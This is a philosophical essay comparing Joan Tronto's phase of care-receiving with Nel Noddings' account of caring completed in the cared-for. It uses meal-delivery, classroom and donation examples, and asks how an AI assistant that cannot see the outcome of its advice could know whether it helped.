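# Care-Receiving as the Test of Care: Tronto, Noddings, and AI Assistants That Cannot See the Outcome

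## The phases of care and the part played by the recipient

The ethics of care is a body of moral philosophy about the relationships between people who need help and those who help them, and about what good help consists of. It took shape in the United States in the 1980s, largely through the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, both accused the older moral theories of a male bias and offered the "voice of care" as an alternative to the language of rights and justice. The political scientist Joan Tronto then argued that care is a political matter as well as a private one.

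Noddings and Tronto both had to address how a helper finds out whether the help did any good, since good intentions and hard work don't show that it did. Both look to the recipient, the person helped, for part of the answer, though they expect rather different things from that person.

### Fisher and Tronto's definition

Tronto and the feminist scholar Berenice Fisher published their definition of care in 1990. *Defining Care* (Tronto, 2008), a journal's reprint of part of Tronto's 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, describes caring as a "species activity" that includes "everything that we do to maintain, continue, and repair ..." so that we can live in it as well as possible. The "world" means our bodies, our selves and our environment.

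In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (2016), Tronto defines care broadly enough to include washing the dishes and filling potholes. An activity is care when its purpose is to keep the world going or mend it. This ordinarily excludes playing, marketing a new product and making a work of art, although dance therapy is both creative and caring. Protection is a borderline case because an army also exists to keep a people going, but protection starts from the harm that others might do, while care starts from what others need.

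Tronto uses "care" even more narrowly, only for cases where both the activity and the disposition to care are present. Someone who checks vital signs in a nursing home and thinks of it purely as a job does caring work without the disposition.

Critics still find the definition too broad because, on their reading, it counts nearly every human activity as care. The philosopher Diemut Bubeck offers a much narrower one, in which care means meeting another person's need face to face when that person could not possibly meet it alone. She calls anything else "service". In an interview, *Care ethics in theory and practice* (Parra Jounou and Tronto, 2024), Tronto still describes every care practice as nested inside another until the whole adds up to everything people do. She admits that the hardest thing is to judge whether a so-called care practice really is one.

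The critics have a point if the definition is meant to separate care from everything else. Its breadth is less of a problem when the question is whether help worked. There it is useful, because it lets Tronto ask that question about a repaired object as well as a nursed patient, and about an agency with two hundred volunteers as well as a mother.

### The four phases, from noticing a need to seeing the result

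Fisher and Tronto divide caring into four phases, which they separate for analysis but regard as connected in practice. Tronto explains most of them through one case, providing meals to people with AIDS.

*Caring about* means noticing that a need exists and judging that someone ought to meet it. For example, someone realises that AIDS leaves some people too weak to get around easily, and wonders how they will shop and eat. This often takes an effort to see things from the other person's position, and many people never make that effort; Tronto mentions passers-by who ignore someone asking for change. The moral quality that belongs to caring about is attentiveness, which Tronto thinks develops with practice, so that people who work in women's shelters become more likely to notice victims of abuse elsewhere.

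*Taking care of* means accepting some responsibility for the need and working out how to respond. Groups such as Gay Men's Health Crisis and Project Open Hand did this for people with AIDS. Their task went well beyond knocking on a door with a hot dinner, because somebody had to find a dependable supply of food, organise the volunteers and raise the money. A person who thinks the problem hopeless never gets this far, however sorry she feels. The quality here is responsibility. (In her later writing Tronto renames the phase "caring for".)

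*Care-giving* is the direct work of meeting the need, as when a volunteer brings a sick person a meal that suits their culture. It nearly always brings the giver into contact with whoever or whatever needs the care. Tronto argues that donating money is usually closer to *taking care of*, since someone still has to use the money to provide the meal. She stresses this because she thinks Americans are too quick to equate paying for something with doing it. The quality that belongs to care-giving is competence. A volunteer may work hard and still not give competent care if the sick person cannot keep the meals down.

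*Care-receiving* is the last phase, in which the recipient responds to the care. A person given a meal may eat it or leave it, feel stronger or not, or say that she would rather hold the spoon herself. Tronto claims that we can know whether the need has been met only from this response. The response need not be spoken. Tronto's examples include a tuned piano that sounds good again and starving children who seem healthier after a meal.

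The quality that goes with care-receiving is responsiveness, which means attending to how the recipient responds, in the recipient's own terms. According to the encyclopedia's account of Tronto, a responsive carer also recognises how easily care can turn into abuse. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto says that to measure the effects of care, people have to know what happened, how the person or thing responded, and what they might do next.

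Tronto's description of care-receiving has changed slightly. In 1993 it was the response of whoever or whatever gets the care. *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) describes it as "the evaluation of how well the care provided had met the caring need". The two descriptions are compatible but refer to different events, since the recipient first responds and someone then takes in that response and judges it. Neither description requires the evaluator to be the person who gave the care.

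Different people usually carry out different phases. Casalini and Re (2021), in *The Political Dimension of Care*, point out that these people often differ in rank and can disagree about what the recipient needs, as a physician and a nurse may. They add that women and people from marginalised groups have traditionally done the hands-on work, while mostly men and the better off have noticed needs and taken responsibility for them. As a result, according to Tronto, the people who pay for care often feel no duty to supervise what passes between giver and receiver, so a recipient with a complaint cannot take it to them. The organiser who raised the money for the meals may sincerely believe that the programme works without ever having met anyone who eats them.

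The process continues after somebody has looked at the result, because looking again at the situation tends to reveal needs that nobody had noticed. For this reason, *The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026), a workshop proposal about social media, presents the phases as a cycle. Tronto treats a smooth passage through all the phases as an ideal for measuring actual care, which she expects to fall short because time and money are limited and the people involved disagree.

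In *Caring Democracy* (2013), Tronto added a fifth phase, *caring with*, which requires that the needs a society recognises and the ways it meets them fit democratic commitments to justice, equality and freedom for all. Kim and colleagues pair this phase with solidarity and treat it more as the social conditions that allow the other four to go well than as a further step.

### Noddings and the caring pair

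Noddings was a schoolteacher before she wrote about care. According to *Nel Noddings, the ethics of care and education*, a survey of her work, she was a teacher and administrator in New Jersey public schools from 1949 to 1972, took a doctorate in educational philosophy, and went on to teach at Stanford. Her 1984 book *Caring* was subtitled *A Feminine Approach to Ethics and Moral Education*, though she later preferred the word "relational" to "feminine".

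Tronto describes care as a process, while Noddings describes it through two people, the *one-caring*, who cares, and the *cared-for*, who receives the care. These are roles within a single encounter, and she expects people in mature relationships to swap them regularly. Even when the relation is necessarily unequal, as between a parent and an infant, she insists that both contribute to it.

Noddings describes two things that happen in the one-caring, one of which is *engrossment*, or full attention to the other person. In a chapter reprinted by Aiken in *Feminist Ethics*, she distinguishes it from empathy, which her dictionary defines as projecting one's own personality into the other. Noddings says that she does the reverse: she puts aside the urge to analyse and plan, and receives the other. In one of her examples, a colleague for whom she has little regard describes over lunch, with his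 guard down, how an experience in the wartime navy led him to become a teacher. She would have acted differently in his place, and her professional opinion of him does not change. But she feels what he says he felt, and from then on she is prepared to care for him.

Noddings also describes *motivational displacement*, in which the one-caring's motives turn towards the needs of the cared-for. In her words, "my motive energy flows toward the other." The one-caring still uses her own judgement. In Noddings' later essay *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, a carer who disapproves of what the other person wants, or lacks the means to provide it, looks for an answer that preserves the relation between them.

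Noddings recognizes that this raises the question of how anyone can know they have really received the other person. She replies that reception is a matter of feeling, so it makes no claim that could be false, and she compares it to pain. Someone with a sharp pain in the mouth may be wrong to call it toothache, but they are not wrong that it hurts. Any mistake comes in moving from the feeling to the assessment.

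That reply may protect engrossment from the sceptic, but a helper has to take that step and is left without assurance that it is right. A mother who shares her baby's distress perfectly can still misjudge whether he is hungry or in pain, and Noddings herself describes the mother watching for a knee drawn up or a fist in the mouth. Noddings also sees a risk once planning begins. The carer turns the other person into a problem to solve, leaves out the awkward details, and may end up caring about the problem instead, so she has to keep coming back to the actual person.

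Noddings holds that a caring relation exists only if the cared-for acknowledges the carer's effort in some way, though a patient's sigh of relief is enough.

### Where the two projects differ

Tronto and Noddings both use the term "caring about," but they mean different things by it. For Tronto, it means noticing any need, including one next door. For Noddings, *caring-about* is concern for people at a distance, such as children starving in Darfur, while *caring-for* is the direct encounter in which one person listens and responds to another.

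Noddings and Tronto disagree about where to begin. Noddings begins with the pair of carer and cared-for, and treats their relation as morally basic. Tronto rejects the pair as a model because she thinks it encourages a sentimental picture of mother and child, something like a romantic couple, and hides how societies actually organise care. To show how unusual exclusive mothering is, she cites a survey of 186 non-industrial societies, in only five of which mothers had sole charge of their children. She says Noddings takes the pair model furthest, claiming that care is corrupted whenever it extends beyond two people, but notes that Noddings later allowed for chains in which A cares for B and B cares for C.

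Tronto and Noddings also disagree about institutions. Noddings would model them on the family. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto replies that family care seems effortless because family members already know what the care is for, who owes what to whom, and how each of them likes things done. An agency has to settle those matters openly, so she wants home-care workers, who work apart in clients' houses, to have paid time together to discuss their work.

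The gap between Tronto and Noddings is easy to exaggerate. Tronto objects that Noddings calls caring "essentially nonrational", yet in the chapter that Aiken reprints, Noddings says that a carer reasons in the service of the other person. Noddings also considers institutions. She suggests that governments are better placed than families to relieve world poverty, and would support a tax for it, but she would not call the result a caring relation by itself. According to the survey of her work, she sees caring-about as a means, which is empty unless it leads to a direct relation of care for someone.

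The difference between Tronto and Noddings is clearest when the recipient is an object. Fisher and Tronto's definition covers care for things and for the environment, so a piano can be a recipient, and its sound shows whether the tuner did the job. For Noddings, the cared-for has to acknowledge the care, which neither a piano nor a charity's accounts can do.

### The case of an AI assistant

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant how to treat a burn on her son's hand. The assistant lists some steps, and she closes the window. Normally, nobody tells the assistant whether she could follow the steps, whether she gave up and drove to a clinic, or how the hand looked two days later.

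In Tronto's terms, the answer is the assistant's share of the care-giving, since the mother does the bandaging. The care-receiving happens in a kitchen after the conversation ends. The assistant can learn little from her silence, because a mother whose son is fine and a mother who found the advice useless both stop typing. Whether a program can be engrossed in anyone, or have the disposition that Tronto asks for, is a separate dispute, because the boy's hand needs to heal either way.

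In her essay on global caring, Noddings describes a person who sends money to feed strangers and usually has no way to receive their response, so the caring relation stays incomplete. Thieves may have taken the food, or the strangers may have needed something else more urgently, and the donor goes on trusting the charity. An assistant is in a similar position, except that for a few minutes the person it is trying to help is there and can answer questions.

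## What Tronto's fourth phase asks

The AI assistant has an exact record of what it told the mother who asked about her son's burn, but the record doesn't show whether the advice was right for his burned hand. Tronto explains in one paragraph of her 1993 book why a helper in that position doesn't yet know enough.

### The 1993 passage

Tronto claims that care-receiving "provides the only way to know that caring needs have actually been met." She then admits, in brackets, that her description of the phases has so far assumed that whoever first noticed the need identified it correctly.

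The people who raised money for the AIDS meals made the large assumption that someone too weak to get around needed food brought to the door, and the volunteers cooked and drove on the same assumption. If it was wrong, nothing in the first three phases would correct it. A man whose sister already fills his fridge, but who can't get to the pharmacy, would receive a hot, well-cooked dinner.

Tronto adds that a helper can perceive the need correctly and still meet it in a way that causes a new problem. A parent may know that a burn should be covered and then cover it with something that sticks to the skin. This kind of mistake is harder to catch than a misjudged need. A visitor who asked the man with the full fridge about medicine would learn that he still has none. But a helper who checks only whether the original need was met will miss the new problem.

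Tronto's example is a woman with limited mobility who prefers to feed herself, though it would be quicker for the volunteer who brings her hot meal to feed her. Suppose he does. He was right that she needed dinner, the food is good, she finishes it, and he gets to his next client on time. Anyone judging by the empty plate would be satisfied. Only the woman can show that something went wrong, by saying so or perhaps by turning her head from the spoon.

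Tronto describes what the woman stands to lose as her dignity. She weighs this against the volunteer's need to reach the next client and asks whose assessment of the more pressing need is more compelling, but she doesn't answer in that passage. The volunteer has a reason to hurry beyond impatience, since the next client is presumably hungry too. The woman's response doesn't settle the conflict, but without it the volunteer wouldn't know there was one. Tronto claims only that if we forget that recipients respond, "we may ignore the existence of these dilemmas" and lose the ability to assess how adequate the care is. She asks a similar question about poor schools, where somebody's account of what the children need will determine how the money is spent.

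In a note to the chapter, Tronto observes that disabled people may wish to "take care of" their own needs, in her sense of taking responsibility for a need and deciding how to meet it, while their care-givers think they are better suited to decide. On that view, the woman with the spoon may want a say in planning the service as well as rating it. The volunteer may be unable to give her one, because someone at the agency has fixed how many homes he must visit before the food goes cold. Tronto remarks that in bureaucracies the people who determine how needs will be met are often far from the actual giving and receiving, and that care may suffer as a result. To do any good, the woman's objection would have to reach whoever plans the route.

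She could also have told him before he picked up the spoon. Care-receiving is the last phase on Tronto's list, but a sensible volunteer asks about problems at the door. Asking early only covers the problems he thinks to ask about, so he still has to look afterwards.

### What counts as a response

Tronto's examples of care-receiving include a tuned piano, a patient who feels better, and starving children who seem healthier. The piano isn't aware of being tuned, and an onlooker can notice that the children seem healthier without their saying anything. Only the patient has something to report that other people can't observe. A response, then, is any change in the recipient that bears on the need, whether or not the recipient is aware of it.

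The piano example also helps separate the response from the judgement. The strings sound at a certain pitch, and someone with a good ear decides whether it is right. The piano cannot judge the result, so the player sets the terms of success. That makes the case easy, because the tuner and owner agree beforehand on what a good result would sound like and can hear it within a minute. The volunteer and the woman have not agreed on what a good dinner is.

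Even a clear response may show how the recipient is now without showing what made the difference. A piano doesn't tune itself, but a patient who feels better on Friday might have felt better without the nurse. Tronto's claim is only that the response tells us whether needs have been met. With people, it is often harder to tell whether this particular care met them.

Twenty years later, Tronto restated the phase in *Caring Democracy*, in a passage quoted in Bennett's *Degrees of Care* (2023). Once the work is done, she writes, there will be a response from the "person, thing, group, animal, plant, or environment" that received the care. The fourth phase is observing that response and judging it, for example by asking whether the care was sufficient or successful. The care receiver need not be the one who responds, because sometimes they cannot. Others on the scene may also be able to assess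 the result.

Tronto says that even a plant will respond to care, and then that some recipients cannot respond. Both statements can be true only if she is using "respond" in two senses. It can mean changing as a result of the care, as a watered plant does, or giving a verdict on the care. A patient in a coma whose fever comes down has responded in the first sense but can't respond in the second, so a nurse has to read the chart and judge on his behalf.

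The restatement also makes someone responsible for the phase. Under the 1993 wording, care-receiving could be something that happens to a recipient. If the phase consists of observing and judging, it doesn't take place unless someone looks, even if the plant is growing well.

Bennett draws three questions from the two passages: whether the needs have been met (the completion question), how well they have been met (the assessment question), and whether there are now other needs (the response question). Bennett mostly shares Tronto's view that the recipient is the best person to answer them, with a well-placed third party answering when the recipient can't, but grants in a note that recipients can be mistaken about their own needs.

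In the case of the hot meal, the answer to the completion question is yes, because the woman has had her dinner. The answer to the assessment question is much less comfortable. Asking the response question might turn up something useful, such as a spoon with a handle she can grip, or a later place on the round so that the volunteer can wait. An agency that asked only whether she had eaten would not learn about these improvements.

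Bennett reads the 1993 passage as treating a need as either met or unmet, and the 2013 passage as allowing for degrees. This seems to overstate the difference. Tronto's questions about assessing care are more explicit in 2013, but she was already concerned in 1993 with how adequately carers provide it, and adequacy comes in degrees.

### Responsiveness, and why inequality calls for it

In a later chapter of *Moral Boundaries*, on the moral elements of care, Tronto introduces responsiveness somewhat puzzlingly as "the responsiveness of the care-receiver to the care." This makes it sound as though the recipient has to supply the virtue. But the demands she then describes fall mostly on carers, who must stay alert to the possibility of abuse and balance their own needs with the recipient's. Her later essay is clearer. In it, she writes that care-receiving "makes us responsive", where "us" means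 the people who want to know what effect their care had. Jesenková (2025), in *The Relationship of Care and Power*, also takes responsiveness to be the provider's response to how the recipient receives the care. This reading also fits the care of objects such as pianos, which cannot supply a virtue.

Tronto explains what responsiveness requires by contrasting it with reciprocity, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought necessary for moral growth. To understand someone's needs, she proposes that we consider the other's position "as that other expresses it", without presuming that the other is exactly like ourselves. Many people would instead put themselves in the other's position.

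Suppose the volunteer is conscientious and does imagine himself in the woman's chair. He pictures being hungry and tired, with stiff hands and a bowl of stew going cold, and thinks he would be grateful if somebody fed him, so he picks up the spoon. He now knows what he would want, but to find out what she wants, he has to go by what she says or does.

Tronto thinks this matters so much in care because care, by its nature, involves vulnerable people and unequal relationships. We often fail to notice our own vulnerability. An office worker doesn't feel dependent on the janitor who empties the bins, but would quickly feel it if the janitor stopped. The dependence of children, or of old and infirm people, is more obvious. Their carers often know more than they do about how to meet their needs, and Tronto worries that carers may therefore come to think they are also better judges of what those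 needs are. She also thinks the political theorist Robert Goodin's argument for protecting the vulnerable can't deal adequately with protectors who assume that they may define the needs of the people they protect.

Between equals, mistakes about what someone wants tend to get corrected. A restaurant customer who gets the wrong dish sends it back. The woman could also refuse the spoon, but she depends on the same volunteer for tomorrow's dinner and may not want him to think she is difficult. The carer therefore has to look for objections that an equal would have raised unprompted.

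The inequality that makes it necessary to attend to the woman's response also makes that response less reliable as evidence, because it gives her a reason to say "thank you, that was lovely" when it wasn't. A satisfaction survey would record the thank-you. Tronto doesn't spell this out in her discussion of responsiveness, but her instruction to watch for abuse would make little sense if carers could trust every thank-you.

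Jesenková argues that even equality wouldn't be enough. A balance of power between carer and recipient makes abuse less likely, but she expects the balance to be temporary without responsiveness. On her account, responsiveness requires the carer to weigh and re-evaluate what she perceives, not just react quickly, and to accept the risk that taking in another person's perspective may change her own. Jesenková also holds that institutions can develop or degrade this ability, which seems right, since a volunteer who is allowed four minutes at each door won't get much practice.

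Her point about institutions doesn't help with recipients who can't express a position at all. Tronto's formula suits the woman with the spoon very well, but it hardly fits the patient in a coma, whose carers have to rely on their own judgement of what he needs. Responsiveness was supposed to check that judgement. Tronto seems to accept this limit, because she adds "if they can" when she says that a democracy should ask recipients how good their care was.

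### Evidence that care worked, or part of what makes it care

The claim that the recipient's response matters could mean that the response is how anyone finds out whether the care succeeded. Or it could mean that the response is part of what makes an action care, so that an action nobody received as care wasn't care.

Suppose a man leaves a bag of groceries on his neighbour's step and moves to another city the next morning. The neighbour, who had no food in the house, eats for a week and assumes a shop delivered to the wrong address. If her response is only evidence of whether he met her need, then he met it and will never know. But if her response is part of what makes the action care, he didn't care for her, because she never took the groceries as care.

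Bennett calls the stronger thesis the recognition claim, which holds that A has cared for B if and only if B recognises A's actions as caring. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher who writes about disability and dependency, defends a version of it. According to Bennett, Kittay takes Tronto's account as support for the pivotal role of the care receiver in her 2019 book *Learning from My Daughter*. Bennett thinks this misinterprets Tronto and concludes that Tronto's account doesn't include the recognition claim, although the abstract of Bennett's article lists Tronto among the three authors who make it.

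Tronto's texts mostly support that conclusion. The reasons she gives in 1993 for including care-receiving all concern knowledge: our perceptions can be wrong, we can miss new problems, and we can lose the ability to assess the care. She also identifies care by its aim, which it can fail to achieve. She says that bureaucracies whose decision-makers never meet the recipients may not provide very good care, not that they provide none. On her account, even a piano can receive care, though it can't recognise anything.

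Her remarks on how to judge care support the same conclusion. Tronto proposes that one way to begin is to consider how well integrated the process is, meaning how well its four phases fit together. A lack of integrity should call attention to a possible problem. She also says that care will rarely meet this ideal. If an action had to meet it to count as care at all, there would be hardly any care in the world, which would be a strange result because her definition is broad enough to include laundry. In her chapter on the moral elements, Tronto states the requirement more firmly, but as a requirement on good care.

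Bennett infers that Tronto's criterion of success is "arguably" the integration of the phases rather than any single phase. Bennett calls Tronto's definition explicative, meaning that it keeps a word's existing meaning and adds a new one. The four phases describe what carers already do and also serve as an ideal for judging it. On such a definition, a carer may still have cared, though perhaps not in the best way, even if the recipient didn't receive the help as care, and the two can go on discussing what to change. Bennett builds on this to propose that care comes in degrees.

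"Criterion" may be a little strong for integration, which Tronto offers as a way to begin. She imagines an underfunded school system that orders a teacher to teach mathematics although he doesn't know any. He does his best, and the people who assigned him can say that they have "taken care of" the problem, but nobody follows up to see whether the students learn. Checking for integration shows where this process has failed: the teacher lacks the competence for the work, and nobody looks at the result. But some processes look smooth only because the recipients are afraid to complain. Tronto expects conflict in nearly all care, so inspectors ought to worry about an agency that reports none. Checking for integration can show inspectors where to look, but they still have to talk to the people receiving the care.

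Other lines in Tronto sound closer to Kittay. In the later essay, she says that "care is not complete until the need is met." In the school example, she complains that nobody makes sure care "is actually occurring", as if teaching that fails were no care at all. She accepts that her emphasis on competence brings her close to consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results, and that many moral philosophers will be uncomfortable about blaming a teacher who did what he could.

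These lines make care depend on the need being met, as well as on the carer's effort. A student might adore her mathematics teacher, feel thoroughly looked after, and still leave the class unable to do fractions. She recognises his actions as caring, but Tronto's complaint about the school still stands. Tronto's essay gives the opposite case of a baby and a patient in a coma, who will not say thank you but whose care is complete once the need is met. Tronto is not entirely consistent about whether failed care is still care, but either way she does not require the recipient to recognise it.

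### Whether the response is the only way to know

Tronto claims that the response is the only way to know whether care has met a need, but her argument doesn't establish this. She shows that a helper who ignores the response can be wrong without realising it, but helpers usually have other evidence too.

The agency's delivery log proves that the meal arrived, which is a fact about care-giving, not care-receiving. Professional standards are more useful. Tronto notes that physicians and engineers must meet a standard of care that accords with the best scientific evidence. A doctor who prescribes a drug that nearly always clears up a certain infection has good grounds for expecting the patient to recover, even before hearing back. Those grounds come from earlier patients, whose recovery somebody observed and recorded. The doctor is relying on other patients' responses, and this patient may not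 have taken the pills.

Experienced people sometimes claim to know without going through any of this. In her essay on caring institutions, Tronto quotes a teacher who says that "you can just tell" which school buildings have caring principals and teachers. Tronto is sure the teacher is right, but she wants to give citizens who lack that tacit knowledge a way to judge institutions too. She doesn't report what the teacher noticed, but it is hard to think what else it could have been besides how the children and staff behaved. If so, the teacher was reading their responses quickly.

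Prevention is a harder case for Tronto, who gives damming floodwaters as an example of care-giving. Suppose engineers finish a dam in a dry decade. The people downstream would have stayed dry without it, so their staying dry is no evidence that the dam is sound. That evidence comes from calculations and from tests on the structure. Tronto's list of possible recipients of care includes things and environments, so one could call the concrete's behavior under load a response to the engineers' care.

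If "response" stretches that far, the claim is hard to deny but not very informative, since it means only that nobody can know whether a need has been met without some evidence of the outcome. That is still worth saying to the administrators who assigned the mathematics teacher. But if a response has to be something the recipient expresses, the claim is false as a general rule. Someone who pays a neighbour's overdue electricity bill can see from the account that the debt is gone without asking her.

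When a need is partly about how the recipient experiences the help, as many ordinary needs are, the caregiver has to rely on the recipient's response to know whether it was met. Tronto gives the example of a child who falls off his bike and skins his knee. An adult can clean the wound and see a few days later that it has healed. But Tronto says that caring for the knee is also about creating the conditions for the child to feel safe in the world, and the adult can't tell whether he feels safe by looking at his knee. She has to go by what he tells her, or by whether he gets back on the bike.

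## Noddings on caring completed in the cared-for

On Tronto's account, the adult who cleaned the boy's skinned knee learns something about how the care turned out when the boy gets back on his bike. Noddings would add that the boy has done his own part, because she thinks caring takes two people and the person cared for also contributes, even if only with a smile.

### The two halves of the condition

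In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) defines a caring relation between two people, W (the one-caring) and X (the cared-for). The relation holds if and only if (i) W cares for X and (ii) X recognises that W cares for X. The caring is mutual if both conditions also hold with W and X swapped, but Noddings doesn't require this. A teacher, for example, may care for a pupil who does not care for her in return.

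The first half covers the carer's side: engrossment, motivational displacement, and a commitment to act for the other person, which she has to keep renewing for as long as the situation lasts. That may be a lifetime with her own child and a few minutes with a stranger. She doesn't have to succeed. Noddings expects only that her reasons would persuade a fair-minded observer that she was acting on the other person's behalf, with some hope of doing him good. A father who dresses a burn according to the best advice he can find has cared for his son in this sense, even if the burn becomes infected. (A computer program may fail this half however good its advice, if it has no motives to redirect.)

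In the second half, "recognises" means that X "receives the caring honestly", without hiding from it or denying it. He recognises the carer's attitude, looking for signs that she has regard for him and isn't treating him perfunctorily. Noddings thinks this attitude matters more to him than anything the carer does. He may politely thank someone for a large favour done grudgingly and resent it for years, while a small favour done generously pleases him more than he shows.

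Noddings sets only two conditions and sees no need to add that W is aware of X's recognition, or that X is aware of W's awareness, and so on. So if a stroke has left a man unable to move or speak, but he knows that the night nurse is kind to him, the two meet both conditions for a caring relation, even though the nurse has no way of telling. Noddings doesn't seem to have wanted that result. At the end of the same chapter she says that the relation requires the "recognition and spontaneous response" of the cared-for, and elsewhere she writes that he responds "in some detectable manner". The man meets the condition on the cared-for if recognition is enough, but not if he must respond detectably. Two of her main reasons for having that condition at all depend on the detectable response.

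### Nods, questions and renewed work

In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) lists a few ways a pupil can show that the caring has reached him. He may return with new energy to a project he and the teacher agreed on, ask a further question, or smile and nod. In 1984 she also mentioned personal delight and "happy growth before her eyes", and a later book that Bennett quotes adds "just a general glow of well-being". The pupil need not direct any of this at the teacher. In Noddings' essay on global caring, a student who happily pursues a line of study his teacher endorsed has done his part even if he never mentions it to her, because she can see the effect.

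Noddings describes a mother whose two children each come home late for dinner. One sees at once that she is worried, apologizes, and eagerly tells her what a wonderful time he has had. The other also apologizes and explains about the traffic. His apology is adequate, but he doesn't respond to the worry and relief in her eyes, and he tells her nothing about his day. She finds, with some chagrin, that she is drawn more to the first child. Noddings says he makes himself easier to care for, because his mother knows what pleases him and what he is trying to do.

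Noddings leaves gratitude off the list for several reasons. An infant has none to give. A carer who seeks thanks has turned her attention back to herself, and Noddings considers demanding a response both futile and uncaring. In a classroom, the teacher has to see the subject from the pupil's side as well as her own, but a pupil who tried to work out the teacher's motives would lose track of his mathematics. Each therefore gives the other something different. Noddings calls this reciprocity, and distinguishes it from the reciprocity of contract theorists because the cared-for doesn't promise to behave as the carer does.

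The word "recognises" is also hard to apply to infants. A newborn who wriggles when his mother picks him up presumably isn't thinking that she cares for him. Noddings draws on the philosopher Martin Buber, who held that a relation can exist even if the person addressed doesn't hear it in his experience. She takes this to mean that the cared-for need not acknowledge the caring in words, or as a proposition, provided that he responds to it. This allows her to include infants, but if thriving under someone's care is enough, recognition is hard to tell from simply doing well.

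### Why Noddings requires a response

One reason is that the response guides what the carer does next. In a passage that Bennett quotes, Noddings writes that the carer "monitors her efforts" through these responses. Her 2012 article gives a classroom example. The teacher asks students to think aloud, or listens while small groups work, and when she hears the same mistake in several groups, she calls the class together to clear it up. Tronto could agree with all of this.

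Noddings also thinks that responses from the cared-for keep the carer going. In *Caring*, a mother holds each of her two babies on her knee. One looks right at her and answers her smiles and funny faces, while the other looks across the room. Both are bright and pleasant, but she admits she enjoys the responsive one more and is a bit baffled by the other. In a later book, which Bennett also quotes, Noddings says that the carers of infants who can't respond normally are "worn down by the lack of completion", and that teachers of unresponsive students suffer in the same way. She suspects that schools contribute to teacher burnout by requiring teachers to produce specified behaviour in students, which reduces the free response that makes the work rewarding.

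These are anecdotes, though most parents would probably believe them. They suggest that caring is hard to keep up without a response, but they don't show that it isn't caring, since the mother of an unresponsive infant is presumably worn out from caring for him. Bennett makes much the same objection, asking whether an accurate description of what carers go through justifies such a strict definition.

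Noddings cites some psychological research that found few differences in child-rearing practices between parents who accepted their children and parents who rejected them, even though the two groups of children behaved differently. She concludes that the attitude itself somehow reaches the child. That may be right, but a difficult child may also turn an accepting parent into a rejecting one, and the researchers may have missed differences in how the parents behaved.

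Her last reason is that the response is the cared-for's own contribution. In *Two Concepts of Caring*, Noddings (1999) complains that traditional moral theory can't recognise anything distinctively moral in what a responsive infant brings to the relation with a parent, though she doesn't claim that the infant is virtuous. She says the same about students, and about feeble old people who can do little more than smile at an effort to help them, and remarks that we find out how much they were giving when they stop. She argues that a carer's goodness depends partly on how the other person treats the carer, so the carer never has sole control over it.

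This is the best of Noddings's reasons because it concerns what a relation is rather than how tired people get. In *Caring's "Third"*, a defence of Noddings, Barbara Stengel (2009) concludes from this that when someone rejects a carer's help, neither person has failed individually, but there is no relation between them. Her example is a teacher, Ms. Stengel, who gives her class a break after a hard morning of standardised tests. One pupil thinks Ms. Stengel always takes care of them, while another thinks she is lazy and taking yet another break. The teacher's motive is the same towards both pupils, but only the first is in a caring relation with her.

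### Caring relations and unmet needs

The break rests the pupil whether he thinks his teacher is lazy or kind. A need can therefore be met without the caring being completed, and Noddings has examples of this and of the reverse.

In Noddings's 2012 article, a student tells his mathematics teacher that he hates school and especially mathematics. She can't simply let him off, because her job is to teach him mathematics. Noddings advises her to put the school's demands aside for a while and talk to him about other things until he trusts her. He may then agree to work at mathematics, or they may agree that another path is reasonable for him. Sometimes the carer has to refuse outright. In *Complexity in Caring and Empathy*, Noddings (2010) says that a carer may even have to convince someone that, for the sake of other people, nobody should satisfy his need.

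The philosopher Steven Steyl reads Noddings as holding that care must meet needs to count as care. Bennett uses her remarks on refusal to show that this is a misreading. Bennett is right about Noddings, though refusal is not the best evidence, because a parent who refuses a child a third ice cream may be meeting a need. Cases in which the carer lacks the means to meet the need are clearer. A nurse who has no stronger painkiller to offer may sit up all night with a patient, who knows that she cares for him even though he is still in pain.

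Noddings illustrates the opposite case with parents who asked a school to let their daughter skip a grade. The girl had read and studied far ahead of her class while in bed with two serious illnesses, and was bored when she returned. The school's team received the parents cordially, said that professional parents always want to push their children, and answered their explanations with "We understand." The girl was large for her age, socially and emotionally advanced, and had a tested IQ of over 160, and the school psychologist eventually recommended that she move up. Despite the recommendation, her parents never again felt comfortable with school officials, and they took over the main responsibility for educating their children.

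Noddings tells the story to show how it feels when officials treat someone as a type. The parents' resentment seems fair, but it doesn't show whether the psychologist was right about the girl. Noddings also criticizes teachers who work conscientiously at what they assume their pupils need, without listening to them, and who say, "Some day you'll thank me for this!" She thinks their efforts often misfire. But a boy who learned to read from a teacher he couldn't stand can still read, and a student who adores her mathematics teacher may still be unable to do fractions. Someone who wants to know whether the help worked has to check what the students can do as well as how they feel about the teacher.

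### The five-dollar donation

Noddings's condition that caring be completed in the cared-for is hardest to meet when the carer never meets the people she wants to help. The philosopher Michael Slote, who hopes to base all of morality on caring, says in *Caring versus the Philosophers* (1999) that a good person cares intensely about people she knows and has a general humanitarian concern for everyone else, and that neither concern far outweighs the other. She doesn't need a rule for balancing them, just as a mother who loves her two children equally doesn't need a rule telling her to. Slote is describing a state of the carer, and she could be in that state even if none of the help she sent arrived.

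Noddings replied by quoting her own 1984 passage about sending five dollars to hunger relief for the children of Cambodia. The donor feels somewhat satisfied and never learns whether the money bought food, guns or a politician's new Cadillac. By 1999 Noddings thought that she had paid too little attention to caring-about, since it is often the only kind of caring available and may be the foundation of justice. But she still treated it as a means to caring-for, so she held the carer responsible for following up to see whether it had led there. As a warning she gives Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who is so busy with distant strangers that she doesn't see the misery in front of her. Noddings thinks that such people also let down the strangers, who justifiably resent it.

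Noddings makes a similar demand of schools where students complain that nobody cares, even though the teachers plainly do. The teachers may deserve full moral credit for their efforts, and perhaps nobody is to blame. Still, she says they can't just tell themselves, "Well, we cared." They have to admit that something has failed and examine the situation that makes caring so difficult.

It is less clear how an ordinary donor is supposed to follow through. In her 2010 commentary on a later book by Slote, Noddings describes looking at a pile of charity appeals and concluding that she can't respond to them all. If following through meant forming a relation with every recipient, it would be hopeless.

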